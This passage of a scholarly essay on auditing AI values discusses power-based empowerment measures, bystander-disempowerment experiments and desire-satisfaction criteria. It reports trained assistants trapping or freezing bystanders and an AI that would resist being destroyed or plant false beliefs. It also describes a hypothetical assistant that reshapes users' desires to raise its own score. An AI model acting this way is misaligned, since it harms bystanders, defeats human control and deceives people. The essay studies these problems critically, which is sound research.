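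Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure depends on the person's own actions. Earlier measures of side effects, such as how many states remain reachable, may show no change when a person can no longer get into a room by herself but other people keep opening the door for her. She still gets what she wants, but she has lost a way to get it herself, which could matter a great deal if the others stopped helping.

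### A measure based on possible goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure a person's power by her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They propose this measure as an objective for an AI system, but an auditor could also use it to evaluate one.

The measure starts with a goal-attainment capability C for each goal, where a goal is a set of states. C is roughly the probability that a person would attain the goal if she had it, reduced for delay. It is 1 if the world is already in one of the goal's states. Otherwise, it is the expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an 80 per cent chance of getting a room in three steps gives C = 0.8 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.78. Calculating C requires a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, including her mistakes.

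Heitzig and Potham give axioms for C, for example that it should be zero only if there is no chance of attaining the goal. The axioms don't fully determine the formula, and Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted probability because it was the simplest formula that satisfies the axioms.

They then combine all of a person's capabilities into her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum covers all her possible goals. If she is certain to attain whichever of k goals she chooses, her power is log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ (zeta) to be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. For example, one colleague can have either of two rooms for certain, while another can try for any of four rooms and gets it half the time. With ζ = 1, both sums would be 2. With ζ = 2, the first colleague's sum is still 2, which gives one bit of power, while the second's is 4 × 0.5²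 = 1, which gives zero bits.

Other axioms explain the rest of the formula. All goals count equally, and adding a goal she can't reach makes no difference. Delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations gives her more power, which requires raising C to some exponent. The logarithm makes the power from independent choices add up. If she can choose any of four rooms and, separately, any of three lunches, she has 12 combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 3.

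Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 partly for symmetry. Complete control over k outcomes gives a person log₂ k bits of power. If the k outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, each has a capability of 1/k, and with ζ = 2 her power is −log₂ k bits. Oddly, this means that a colleague whom the assistant always puts in the windowless room has zero bits, while one who gets any of four rooms by lottery has −2. Most people would surely prefer the lottery if any of the other rooms were nicer.

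The measure deals sensibly with people's limitations. If an assistant offers a colleague a very long list of rooms, she is more likely to pick the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham represent her reliability by a number β and show that, with ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or about six when β = 2. By their formula, six options give her about 1.09 bits and twenty give her only 0.65. An assistant that maximised empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it would offer as many options as possible.

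A more serious problem is how to list the goals. An auditor who counted "a room with the blinds up" and "a room with the blinds down" as separate goals would give an extra bit to everyone who could work the blinds. The manager would seem more powerful than the team merely because she had described his goals in more detail. Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and suggest counting each possible state of the modelled world as one goal, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

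They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, and updating the weights as the AI learns more. This would solve the problem of the room with the screen, though it brings back some of the difficulty of finding out what people want. Weighting seems worth doing wherever the auditor has decent evidence of people's goals.

### Adding up across people

The last step is to combine the power of several people into an aggregate:

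P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone in the group, which for Heitzig and Potham means every human. The parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly the measure favours people with little power, and it can be any positive number. We can therefore use ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the values Heitzig and Potham chose in an earlier paper.

Suppose a user and a bystander each have 2 bits, so each can reliably reach any of four goals. An assistant then raises the user to 3 bits, or eight goals, and reduces the bystander to 0 bits, or one goal.

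| | User | Bystander | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2⁻² + 2⁻² = 0.5 | 1 |
| After | 3 bits | 0 bits | 2⁻³ + 2⁰ = 1.125 | about −0.17 |

The number of goals the user and the bystander can attain between them has risen from eight to nine, so an auditor who added up goals would call this an improvement. But P falls sharply because the bystander has lost all choice. No further gain for the user could make up for that loss, because even if the user had unlimited power, the sum would still be 1 and P would be zero. If the bystander had kept three of the four goals, the user's gain would have outweighed the loss, and P would have risen to about 1.13. If the bystander had kept only two, P would have fallen to about 0.68.

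Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from several requirements. The total must not depend on who has which amount of power. Adding someone with unlimited power must not change it, because the measure is meant to detect disempowerment. They then add either of two axioms. Under the first, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Under the second, some losses to one person are so great that no gain to an equally powerful person can outweigh them. The rest of the derivation is similar to the one for individual power.

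An auditor should use P only to compare situations with the same people in them, because adding people can lower P without making anyone worse off. For example, P is 1 for two people with 2 bits each and 0 for four such people.

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) because it protects a person's last choice between two options. If two people each have one bit, no gain to one can compensate for reducing the other to zero. They acknowledge in the later paper that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

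For larger groups, though, ξ = 1 gives much weaker protection. Imagine three people who can each choose between two goals. Taking away one person's choice raises P overall if the other two can then choose among more than four goals each. In a group of a hundred, the other 99 would each need only to go from 2 goals to slightly more than 2.02, which could happen if their options became a little more reliable. To rule out such trade-offs for a hundred people, ξ would have to be at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6. The right value therefore depends on the size of the office and how much its members care about equality, which they would need to understand before agreeing on a value.

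Since each C lies between 0 and 1, the measure avoids the familiar problem of one person outweighing everyone else by having enormously strong desires. But it does so by ignoring how strong desires are, so being able to sit by a window counts as much as being able to go home safely. In the formula for T, stronger desires were supposed to count for more. Heitzig and Potham have made people's power comparable by deciding to count all goals equally, and an auditor who used their measure would be accepting that decision.

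There is little experimental evidence so far. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a robot in a grid world learned to increase the power of one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. The experiment included only one person, so it did not test how the measure balances one person's power against another's.

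A measure that is useful for evaluating an AI may still be a bad objective for the AI to pursue. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI pursuing their measure would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham propose only "soft" maximisation, in which the AI favours actions that score higher on the measure without always choosing the highest-scoring one, partly because the measure may leave out important aspects of power.

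### How often help disempowers a bystander

Yang and colleagues tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant learns to help someone else. They define bystander disempowerment as the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant minus the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant:

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

Here J is the sum of the bystander's empowerment over an episode, with slightly less weight on later steps. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to the reference, which in the experiments was an assistant that acted at random.

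The test world was a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal square, and when one of them reached it, a new goal appeared somewhere else. The assistant received no reward for anything that happened to the bystander. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four sets of abilities and tested each in 100 randomly generated layouts. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

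| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Greater ability did not always make things worse. When the assistant could move any box, its objective mattered much more. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander as interference and freezes them whenever they get in the way. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had learned to expect random movements from the bystander and had less reason to stop them.

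The assistants did harm in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal. Some built a narrow passage and blocked it. In one layout the bystander started off trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. Whether the last case counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant, but a random assistant would presumably have moved the box eventually.

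Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. The 96 per cent result is strong evidence that a capable assistant with the wrong objective can be very bad for bystanders. The middling results are less convincing. Any fall in empowerment counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would score about 50 per cent by chance. The figures of 27 and 31 per cent suggest that those assistants usually left the bystander better off than the random assistant did.

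The empowerment estimates also don't account for how the assistant would respond to the bystander. The algorithm looks three steps ahead and treats every move as random, including the assistant's, except the first move of the person whose empowerment is being estimated. It therefore detects an assistant that has put the bystander in a bad position, but not one that would block the bystander's next move.

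They also proved a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. Some of an assistant's actions help the user but reduce the bystander's future empowerment by at least a certain amount. We multiply that amount by how many more such actions the trained assistant takes than the reference assistant. If the result is larger than everything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander is worse off overall. For example, ten extra actions that each remove at least 0.2 bits outweigh gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere. The theorem mostly just adds up gains and losses, but it explains why the layout alone doesn't determine the result, because an opportunity to help the user while disempowering the bystander does no harm unless the assistant takes it.

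The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They don't say how much of the user's success the assistant should give up for the bystander. Their assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander could take, which may be unrealistic in a crowded building.

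These assistants learned from scratch in a toy world, and language models may behave differently. The drug-company scenario that Del Pinal and colleagues tested in 2026 is closer to real use, since the model worked for an employer and the patients were bystanders. The virtuous Qwen model authorised the shipment much less often than the subordinate one, so the bystanders' prospects again depended heavily on the values the developers had trained into the model. But the researchers counted authorisations, and to measure disempowerment they would have had to model what the patients could do afterwards, such as stop taking the drug, get treatment or go back to work.

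### From a policy to a disposition

Each of these methods evaluates a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every state of a modelled world. An auditor needs several other things to evaluate a disposition.

She needs a sufficiently accurate model of the office, including how people would respond to the assistant. The user and bystander in the grid world followed fixed rules, but real colleagues might adapt by booking rooms earlier themselves. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about how humans behave. She also needs to know what the assistant would do in each state. A language model doesn't come with a table of its choices, so she has to estimate them from its behaviour.

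Finally, she needs a realistic range of circumstances. Yang and colleagues trained a new assistant in each layout, so the hundred assistants in each group had different policies but the same objective and abilities. The percentages are therefore evidence about the tendencies that an objective produces, which are closer to a disposition than a single policy is. But the layouts are not a sample of real buildings. The program that generated them was designed to start the user in places where boxes could trap them.

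With such a range of circumstances, the auditor could put P into the formula for T in place of F. Suppose that in quiet weeks the grabbing assistant raises the manager from 2 bits to 3 and leaves a colleague at 2, so P rises from 1 to about 1.42. In busy weeks it does what the assistant in the earlier example did, and P falls from 1 to −0.17. If 20 per cent of weeks are busy, then

T = 0.8 × 0.415 + 0.2 × (−1.170) ≈ +0.10,

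and the disposition tends to help, though only slightly.

Heitzig and Potham would not average P this way, because they want an AI to avoid uncertain outcomes. In the simplest version of their method for a single moment, we average 2^(−P) and convert the result back into bits. The baseline is still 1. The grabbing assistant comes to −log₂(0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1.125) = −log₂ 0.525, or about 0.93, so it now does slightly more harm than good. The result changes only because this calculation gives more weight to the weeks in which the colleague has no choice.

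## Whether bad desires count

Some of the desires people have, and some of the goals they might have, will be cruel, so an auditor who counts either will count cruel ones. Suppose an AI runs the online forum of a small town, where a thousand residents want to see one neighbour, Walter, humiliated. The AI tends to give residents what most of them want, so it promotes the posts that mock him. If each resident's desire has a strength of 1 and Walter's desire to be left alone has a strength of 100, the AI fulfils desires with a total strength of 1,000 and thwarts one with a strength of 100, a net gain of 900.

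### The cruel majority

As an objection to the criterion, the argument runs:

1. Most people in some community want to see a minority's desires thwarted.
2. An AI disposed to oblige them fulfils more desires than it thwarts, even after allowing for how strong the desires are.
3. According to the criterion, an AI's values are good to the extent that having them tends to fulfil the desires of others.
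4. So, according to the criterion, the disposition to oblige this majority is good.
5. That disposition is not good, so the criterion is wrong.

In 2016, one of Fyfe's critics put a similar argument to him about people's desires rather than an AI's. The critic added that a committed desirist could accept the conclusion and say that our moral intuitions are mistaken.

Utilitarians have long faced this problem. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, describes the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society where most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that just knowing it exists upsets them. A utilitarian calculation could then favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism, considered such cases unrealistic. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering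 this would cause. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense.

Chang replies that nobody needs an intense desire if enough people have a mild one. A hundred residents cancel out Walter's desire, and one more outweighs it. Chang also gives less extreme examples, such as laws on segregation or immigration, where the arguments might be closely balanced until somebody counted the satisfaction of racists and xenophobes as a benefit. These seem more worrying for an auditor than Hare's Nazi, because an AI that makes thousands of close decisions would have many chances to decide one on the basis of people's contempt.

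### Fyfe's reply

On Atheist Ethicist, Fyfe begins by asking whether the people in the first premise are human. If they are, their desire to thwart the minority could change, and we can ask what reasons anyone has to keep it or get rid of it. The minority and their friends have reason to condemn it. More importantly, people are always at risk from one another, through war, theft, assault and fraud, so nearly everyone has strong reasons to encourage a general aversion to thwarting others. These are also reasons to condemn the majority's desire and perhaps to punish those who act on it.

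The critic might answer that Fyfe has to accept the majority's desire as a premise. Fyfe accepts that the majority could have the desire, but he says that if he must also accept that nobody may criticise it, the critic has assumed that desirism is false in order to prove it false.

Finally, the critic might stipulate that the majority are always kind to one another and so don't need a general aversion to cruelty. Fyfe says that we are then discussing an alien species rather than humans, and that a science fiction author would have to tell us much more about them before we could say what they ought to do. Even so, our own reasons for discouraging cruelty would lead us to side with the alien minority.

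We can judge whether the majority's desire is good by comparing a town where everybody wants Walter humiliated with a town where nobody does. In the second town Walter is left in peace, and nobody misses the mockery because nobody wants it. Fulfilling the cruel desire therefore doesn't count in its favor, and its only effect on other desires is Walter's loss of 100. The commenter Shaun conceded that the second step of the argument would be false if Fyfe meant this kind of comparison.

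But an auditor is evaluating the AI's disposition, and the thousand cruel desires exist whether or not the AI satisfies them. The criterion as it stands counts them because they belong to other people, so the total is still +900. Fyfe has shown that the residents ought to be different, but the auditor still doesn't know how to score an AI that serves them as they are.

Fyfe's main reason can still change the score if giving the residents what they want has further effects. Suppose that mocking Walter on the forum makes people nastier to one another in general, and each of the thousand residents loses one unit. The total is then 900 − 1,000 = −100. This is quite plausible, and an auditor who counted only the first week's reactions would miss it. But the verdict now depends on the cruelty spreading. If Walter belongs to a group that the others despise and can never join, they might mock him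 for years without becoming less considerate to each other.

That is also why Fyfe's talk of aliens seems too hasty. People can treat their own group decently and another group appallingly without having an alien psychology, and Chang points to violent ethnic hatreds that already exist. Some defenders of utilitarianism hope that good policies will change people's cruel preferences. Chang replies that we would still oppose genocide even if we became convinced that a majority's hatred could never change. This objection also applies to Fyfe, who thinks it is useless to condemn a desire that condemnation cannot change, though he could still recommend punishing people who acted on it.

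### Circular weights

Fyfe does have a way to give the residents' desires less weight. His definition of a good desire is circular, so evaluating a desire also means evaluating the desires it fulfils. He compares this circle to the way words get their meaning from other words, whose meaning depends in turn on the first. He also compares it to coherence theories of justification, which hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, which are justified in the same way.

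He doesn't explain how to calculate anything this way, so the following rule is a reconstruction. Every desire starts with a weight of 1. In each round we recalculate all the weights:

wᵢ = max(0, 1 + ½ Σ eᵢⱼwⱼ)

Here eᵢⱼ is +1 if desire i tends to fulfil desire j, −1 if it tends to thwart it, and 0 if it does neither. A desire therefore gains weight by fulfilling desires that have weight and loses weight by thwarting them.

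One case involves three people: a resident who wants to mock Walter, Walter himself, and a neighbour who wants a civil forum. The mocker's desire thwarts the other two people's. Walter and the neighbour both ask people to calm down, so their desires help each other and thwart the mocker's. In a second case, another mocker, who eggs on the first, takes the neighbour's place.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Settles at |
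|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With the neighbour** | | | | |
| Mocker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walter | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **With a second mocker** | | | | |
| Mocker | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second mocker | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Walter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the neighbour there, the mocker's cruel desire gets no weight. With a second mocker there instead, its weight doubles, and Walter's desire to be left alone gets none. Any rule that looks only at which desires help or thwart which will have the same problem. In both cases two desires support each other and oppose a third, so the rule must treat the outnumbered desire the same way, whether it is the mocker's or Walter's.

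Coherence theories of justification face a similar difficulty, since a consistent fairy tale can be as coherent as a true history. The circularity in Fyfe's definition is therefore not a mistake, but it doesn't count against cruelty either. His case against cruelty depends on his empirical claim that most of the desires people actually have are like the neighbour's. The mockers, for example, presumably want not to be humiliated themselves. If we add those two desires and assume that mocking Walter puts everyone at risk, each mocker's original desire helps one other desire and thwarts three. The weights of both original desires fall to zero in the first round and stay there, though we would have to rescale the other weights to stop them from growing without limit. If the mockers were never at risk, adding the two desires would leave Walter outnumbered.

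Giving cruel desires less weight may not be enough. They would have to count for less than a tenth of their strength to reverse the verdict on the forum, and for less than a ten-thousandth if there were a million cruel residents. Chang concludes that a theory has to exclude such preferences entirely, because a large enough majority will prevail if they keep any weight.

### Excluding malice

John Harsanyi, whose theorem about adding up preferences came up earlier, excluded some of them. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, he first replaces people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Any residents who hate Walter only because they wrongly believe he poisoned a dog would then stop hating him. But some people would still want to hurt others however well informed they were, so Harsanyi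 also excludes "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

His reason is that utilitarians care about satisfying people's preferences out of general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community and his other preferences count in full, but his hostile preferences are excluded.

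This seems right for the residents, but it is harder to apply to the rest of Harsanyi's list. A woman who resents her manager's bonus because she did the work may have a good complaint, and an auditor who dropped every resentful desire would drop hers. Harsanyi acknowledges he has no clear test. He thinks the exclusion is a special case of ignoring illegitimate interests, a principle he takes from the philosopher Leonard Nelson, but says Nelson offered no formal way of telling which interests are legitimate.

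### Excluding preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would count only personal preferences, which are about what a person has or does herself. He would leave out external preferences, which are about what other people should have or do. His example is a white applicant who favours a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may want a better chance of getting in, which is a personal preference, or he may dislike seeing the races mix, which is an external one.

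The distinction is easier to apply than Harsanyi's, because an auditor doesn't have to decide which feelings are antisocial. It also covers meddling that involves no malice. Sen and Williams describe Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They suggest that his desire about her reading need not be more important than his desire about his own just because it is stronger.

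Dworkin argued that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. If we count both what Walter's neighbours want for themselves and what they want to happen to him, his prospects depend on how much they like him. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring part of what somebody wants looks more like undercounting. Chang thinks the charge of double counting assumes what it needs to prove, and prefers to say that these preferences conflict with the equal concern for everyone that makes adding up preferences attractive.

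Dworkin's point about popularity also counts against part of Fyfe's reply. Fyfe says that the minority's friends, and even people on other planets, have reasons to side with them. If 10,000 outsiders each had a desire of strength 0.1 that Walter be left alone, they would add 1,000 to his side and reverse the verdict. But then a man no outsiders cared about would get less protection than Walter, though he would suffer just as much.

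The drawback of Dworkin's rule is that it excludes kind desires along with cruel ones. A father's desire for his child to be healthy is an external preference, and so is anyone's hope that a friend gets a job. The rule still counts the child's and the friend's own desires, but it gives no weight to the father's. Harsanyi originally counted people's affection for their families and friends, but later accepted Dworkin's exclusion. Chang accepts it too, arguing that most affection is partial and that a public decision that gave it weight would favour people with many well-wishers.

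Dworkin went further and excluded personal preferences that depend on external ones. Chang objects that we would then have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them do less of it. He would count whatever people want for their own lives, including what they want for moral reasons, and exclude only what they want for other people's. On his view, an AI would get credit for helping a vegetarian avoid meat, but not for hiding the meat dishes from her colleagues at her request.

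### Filtering by people's own standards

In *Laundering preferences* (2010), the political theorist Robert Goodin looks to people's other preferences for grounds to ignore their nasty ones. He says utilitarians are embarrassed because a bare count of utility can't distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which filter outputs by forbidding certain decisions. Goodin prefers to filter inputs by keeping certain preferences out of the calculation.

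On the forum, a rule against promoting posts that mock people would be an output filter. It would stop the mockery, but the AI could still give weight to the residents' contempt when deciding whose complaint to answer first, which would always put Walter last. An input filter would protect him in that decision too.

Goodin gives several reasons for filtering. Some people wish they didn't have their spiteful desires, as many smokers wish they didn't want to smoke, and we respect such a person by ignoring the desire he disowns. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does. Goodin also argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public respect for his victim, which a policy provides by ignoring his wish to degrade people.

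These grounds don't cover every case. A sadist may be content with his desires and refuse any agreement, especially if he belongs to a large majority and has little to fear. He might also enjoy kicking dogs just as much. Goodin's last resort is close to Harsanyi's argument that we add up people's preferences out of concern for them, so we can leave out those that conflict with that concern. This covers every case, but it relies on why we count preferences rather than on anything the sadist wants.

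### Counting every desire as welfare

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that getting what we actually want is always good for us in itself, whatever it is. He discusses a terrorist, first described by Fred Feldman, who wants nothing more than to see children suffer and spends his life making it happen. Heathwood accepts that the terrorist is well off. He thinks this explains part of our outrage, because we find it unjust that such a horrible person is doing so well.

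Heathwood distinguishes what is good for a person from what is good overall. If success would be good for the terrorist, he has a reason to pursue it, but it doesn't follow that his success is good overall or that anyone should allow it. Other people have a reason to help him only if the result would be good overall, which may depend on whether he deserves his welfare and whether it comes from something base.

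An auditor can therefore agree with Heathwood about welfare and with Harsanyi about what to count. She would record that the mockers got what they wanted and were better off for it, but give the AI no credit for helping them. The current criterion does give it credit, because it counts every fulfilled desire in the AI's favour. *Evil Pleasure* isolates the problem with a case in which two superheroes stop the same criminals, cause them the same suffering and achieve the same good results, but only one enjoys the suffering. If his pleasure adds to his well-being, a utilitarian has to prefer the world with the sadistic superhero, which seems wrong.

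### Reluctant sadists

Richard Chappell's *Conscientious Sadism* (2021) makes it harder to say which desires we should exclude. It describes a large population that can feel pleasure only if somebody tortures an unwilling innocent person. Otherwise, everyone's experiences will be neutral. The sadists are conscientious utilitarians who regret the victim's suffering, would prefer the same pleasure without it, and would each agree to be tortured for the others' benefit if that were possible.

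Chappell suggests a test in which you can temporarily switch off the sadists' pleasure during the torture without affecting the victim. He is inclined to think that switching it off would be good if the sadists were malicious, but more inclined to think it would be bad if they were reluctant. This suggests that we object to malice, and that the pleasure would otherwise have some value. One of his readers disagrees and thinks we ought to switch it off in both cases.

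Chappell then distinguishes two kinds of reluctant sadist. "Incidental" sadists want only pleasure, but a quirk of their psychology makes them feel it when other people suffer. "Duty-constrained" sadists want others to suffer, but act on the desire only when they believe that doing so will increase total pleasure. Chappell thinks that satisfying the duty-constrained sadists' desire plausibly has no value, even if it makes them better off, because the desire is bad. He regards the incidental sadists as people of good will.

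Another reader asks what would happen if an actor pretended to suffer. Under the criterion, the answer depends on what each sadist wants. The incidental sadists would get the pleasure they wanted, and nobody would be hurt. The duty-constrained sadists might feel the same pleasure, but their desire for somebody to suffer would remain unfulfilled. An AI that generated convincing videos of invented victims might therefore do some good for the incidental sadists.

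Chappell rules out such alternatives, and without them the incidental sadists are a problem for every filter. Their desire for pleasure is neither malicious nor about anyone else's life, so Harsanyi and Dworkin would both count it. With a thousand incidental sadists at strength 1 and a victim at strength 100, the total is +900 again. If torturing the victim is still wrong, as many people would say, the mistake must be letting many small gains outweigh one terrible loss, since no bad desires were counted. The auditor would need a separate limit on these trade-offs, such as a right not to be tortured or a total that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off.

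### An AI that helps a spiteful user

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to give him a room that his colleague Priya has booked. His desire has a strength of 10 and hers a strength of 8. He might want to work in the room, want a friend to have it, or want Priya to look foolish in front of a client. In the second case, the friend also wants the room, with a strength of 3. The table gives the assistant's score for agreeing in each case.

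| Why he wants the room | Count everything | Exclude malice (Harsanyi) | Exclude preferences about others (Dworkin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To work in it | 10 − 8 = +2 | +2 | +2 |
| For his friend | 10 + 3 − 8 = +5 | +5 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| To embarrass Priya | 10 − 8 = +2 | −8 | −8 |

Goodin would reach −8 in the last case, at least when he argues from the purpose of the count. Heathwood's theory of welfare implies that the user gains 10 but leaves open whether the assistant deserves any credit for that gain.

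Excluding malice seems the best choice for an audit. It gives the assistant no reason to help embarrass Priya, and it doesn't require the auditor to disregard friendship. The auditor should add Dworkin's rule where people want to control how others live, as Mr A does, and where popularity would otherwise decide who gets something. None of these rules excludes the desire of a fraudster who only wants money, which is selfish rather than malicious, so the auditor has to rely on his victims' losses outweighing his gain.

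The assistant often won't know why somebody wants a room, but the auditor writes the test cases, so she can specify the user's motive and decide how much of it to reveal. If 49 users in 50 want to work in the room and one is secretly spiteful, an assistant that agrees to every request scores 49 × 2 − 8 = +90. This is a good disposition on these figures, and questioning everyone about their motives might well be worse. An assistant that still agrees after the user has said he wants to embarrass Priya has a different and much worse disposition. The auditor should test for it separately, because such requests may be too rare to affect the average.

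### Measures that ignore people's goals

Measures of power based on possible goals don't depend on what people actually want, so they count "Priya is humiliated" as a goal like any other. By these measures, giving someone the means to humiliate her increases that person's power. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI pursuing their measure would still tend not to give people the means to harm others, because the measure is averse to inequality. They offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, and acknowledge that they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power.

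A simple calculation gives their hypothesis some support. Suppose, as before, that a user and a bystander have four goals each, which makes the sum inside the aggregate 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 (lower is better). A weapon would give the user a fifth goal, to leave the bystander with only one. If he never uses it, the sum falls to 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45. If he does, it rises to 1/5 + 1 = 1.2. If he uses it with probability q, the expected sum is 0.45 + 0.75q, which is below 0.5 only if q is less than 1/15, or about 7 per cent. The AI would therefore withhold the weapon from anyone it thought more likely than that to use it.

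But Heitzig and Potham's AI forms no beliefs about what people want. If it treats the user's five goals as equally likely, q is 1/5 for everyone, and the AI will refuse the weapon to even the most trustworthy user. Suppose it can instead offer a kitchen knife, which adds three harmless goals as well as the harmful one. The user then has eight goals, q is 1/8, and the average is 1/8 + (7/8 × 1/4) + (1/8 × 1), or about 0.47. The AI will hand over the knife, even to somebody who has just threatened the bystander. Weighting goals by the evidence for them, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for later work, would let the AI take the threat into account.

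An auditor might instead try to delete malicious goals from the list. This is difficult because Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, and the state in which the user has the room and Priya does not is the same whether he wanted to work there or to embarrass her. The auditor would need evidence about his motives to distinguish these goals, and Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to work without such evidence.

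## Desires that the AI itself has changed

If an AI is judged by how well people's desires are fulfilled, it can score well by making people want whatever is easy to give them. For an assistant that talks to people all day, changing what they want may be easier than supplying it. Excluding malicious desires does not solve this problem, because the auditor still takes the remaining desires as given.

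Suppose ten people in the office each want a room for a weekly meeting, with a strength of 5, and only four rooms are free. If the assistant allocates the rooms, four desires come true and six don't, so the total is 20 − 30 = −10. A second assistant instead sends everyone articles about how meetings waste time, until all ten would rather exchange written updates, also with a strength of 5. They exchange updates and nobody uses the rooms. The total is now +50 if we count the desires people have after reading the articles, which is 60 better than the first assistant's total, but −50 if we count the desires they had before, which is 40 worse.

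### Fulfilling desires and creating them

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that someone who values satisfying desires should try to satisfy the ones people already have, and be neutral about giving people new desires in order to satisfy them. He modelled this on a view in population ethics, that we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create more happy people. Derek Parfit's example of a drug supports Barry. The drug's only effect is to make a woman wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which she can always satisfy at once. She satisfies a new desire every day, but Parfit thought she would be no better off.

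This is harder to say about a friend who introduces you to a dish or a hobby that you come to love. Someone who cares about almost nothing also seems to be missing something, even if none of her desires are frustrated. And fulfilling a person's desire usually does her some good, wherever the desire came from, so if the assistant has talked a colleague into wanting a standing desk, a workmate who buys her one has been kind.

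An auditor could therefore let the answer depend on whose conduct she is judging. The workmate would get credit for supplying the desk, but the assistant would get none for doing the same, since the desire exists only because of what the assistant did. This is less odd as a way of deciding how much credit an AI deserves than as a theory of well-being, which would make how well the colleague's life is going depend on whose conduct is being judged. Desires the AI created should still count against it if they go unfulfilled, because making people crave things they can't have harms them.

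### Judging a change from before or after

The auditor must also decide what to do about the ten desires for meetings, now that those desires no longer exist. *The Desire Machine* presents the general puzzle through an imaginary device that makes you want everything that actually happens. You would never be frustrated, but you would lose all motivation to act.

If we judge a change of desire by the desires a person had before it, nearly every change looks like a mistake, since people are less likely to bring about what they have stopped wanting. By that standard, a woman who wanted to be an astronaut when she was six should never have given it up. If we judge by the desires she has afterwards, the best desires are the ones that are easiest to satisfy. Someone who could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby should choose woodworking, because she can do it. By the same reasoning,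 the best desires of all are those the world already satisfies, which are the ones the machine provides.

One reply is that a change is reasonable if it makes a person's desires fit together better. But an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, and a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. *The Desire Machine* proposes instead that a satisfied desire adds more to a person's well-being the more its object is worth wanting. On this view the machine does badly, because it makes people want every injustice that occurs. This solves the puzzle, but it requires the auditor to decide what is worth wanting, which a criterion based on people's own desires was meant to avoid.

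People can also stop wanting what they can't get, even when no one is trying to change their desires. Philosophers call this adaptive preference. If the grabbing assistant keeps taking the rooms, some colleagues will stop wanting rooms, and an auditor who visits after a year will give it a better score than one who visits in the first week. Counting possible goals avoids this error, but it doesn't help with the campaign against meetings, because anyone who still wanted a room could easily get one.

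### Rewards that an AI can influence

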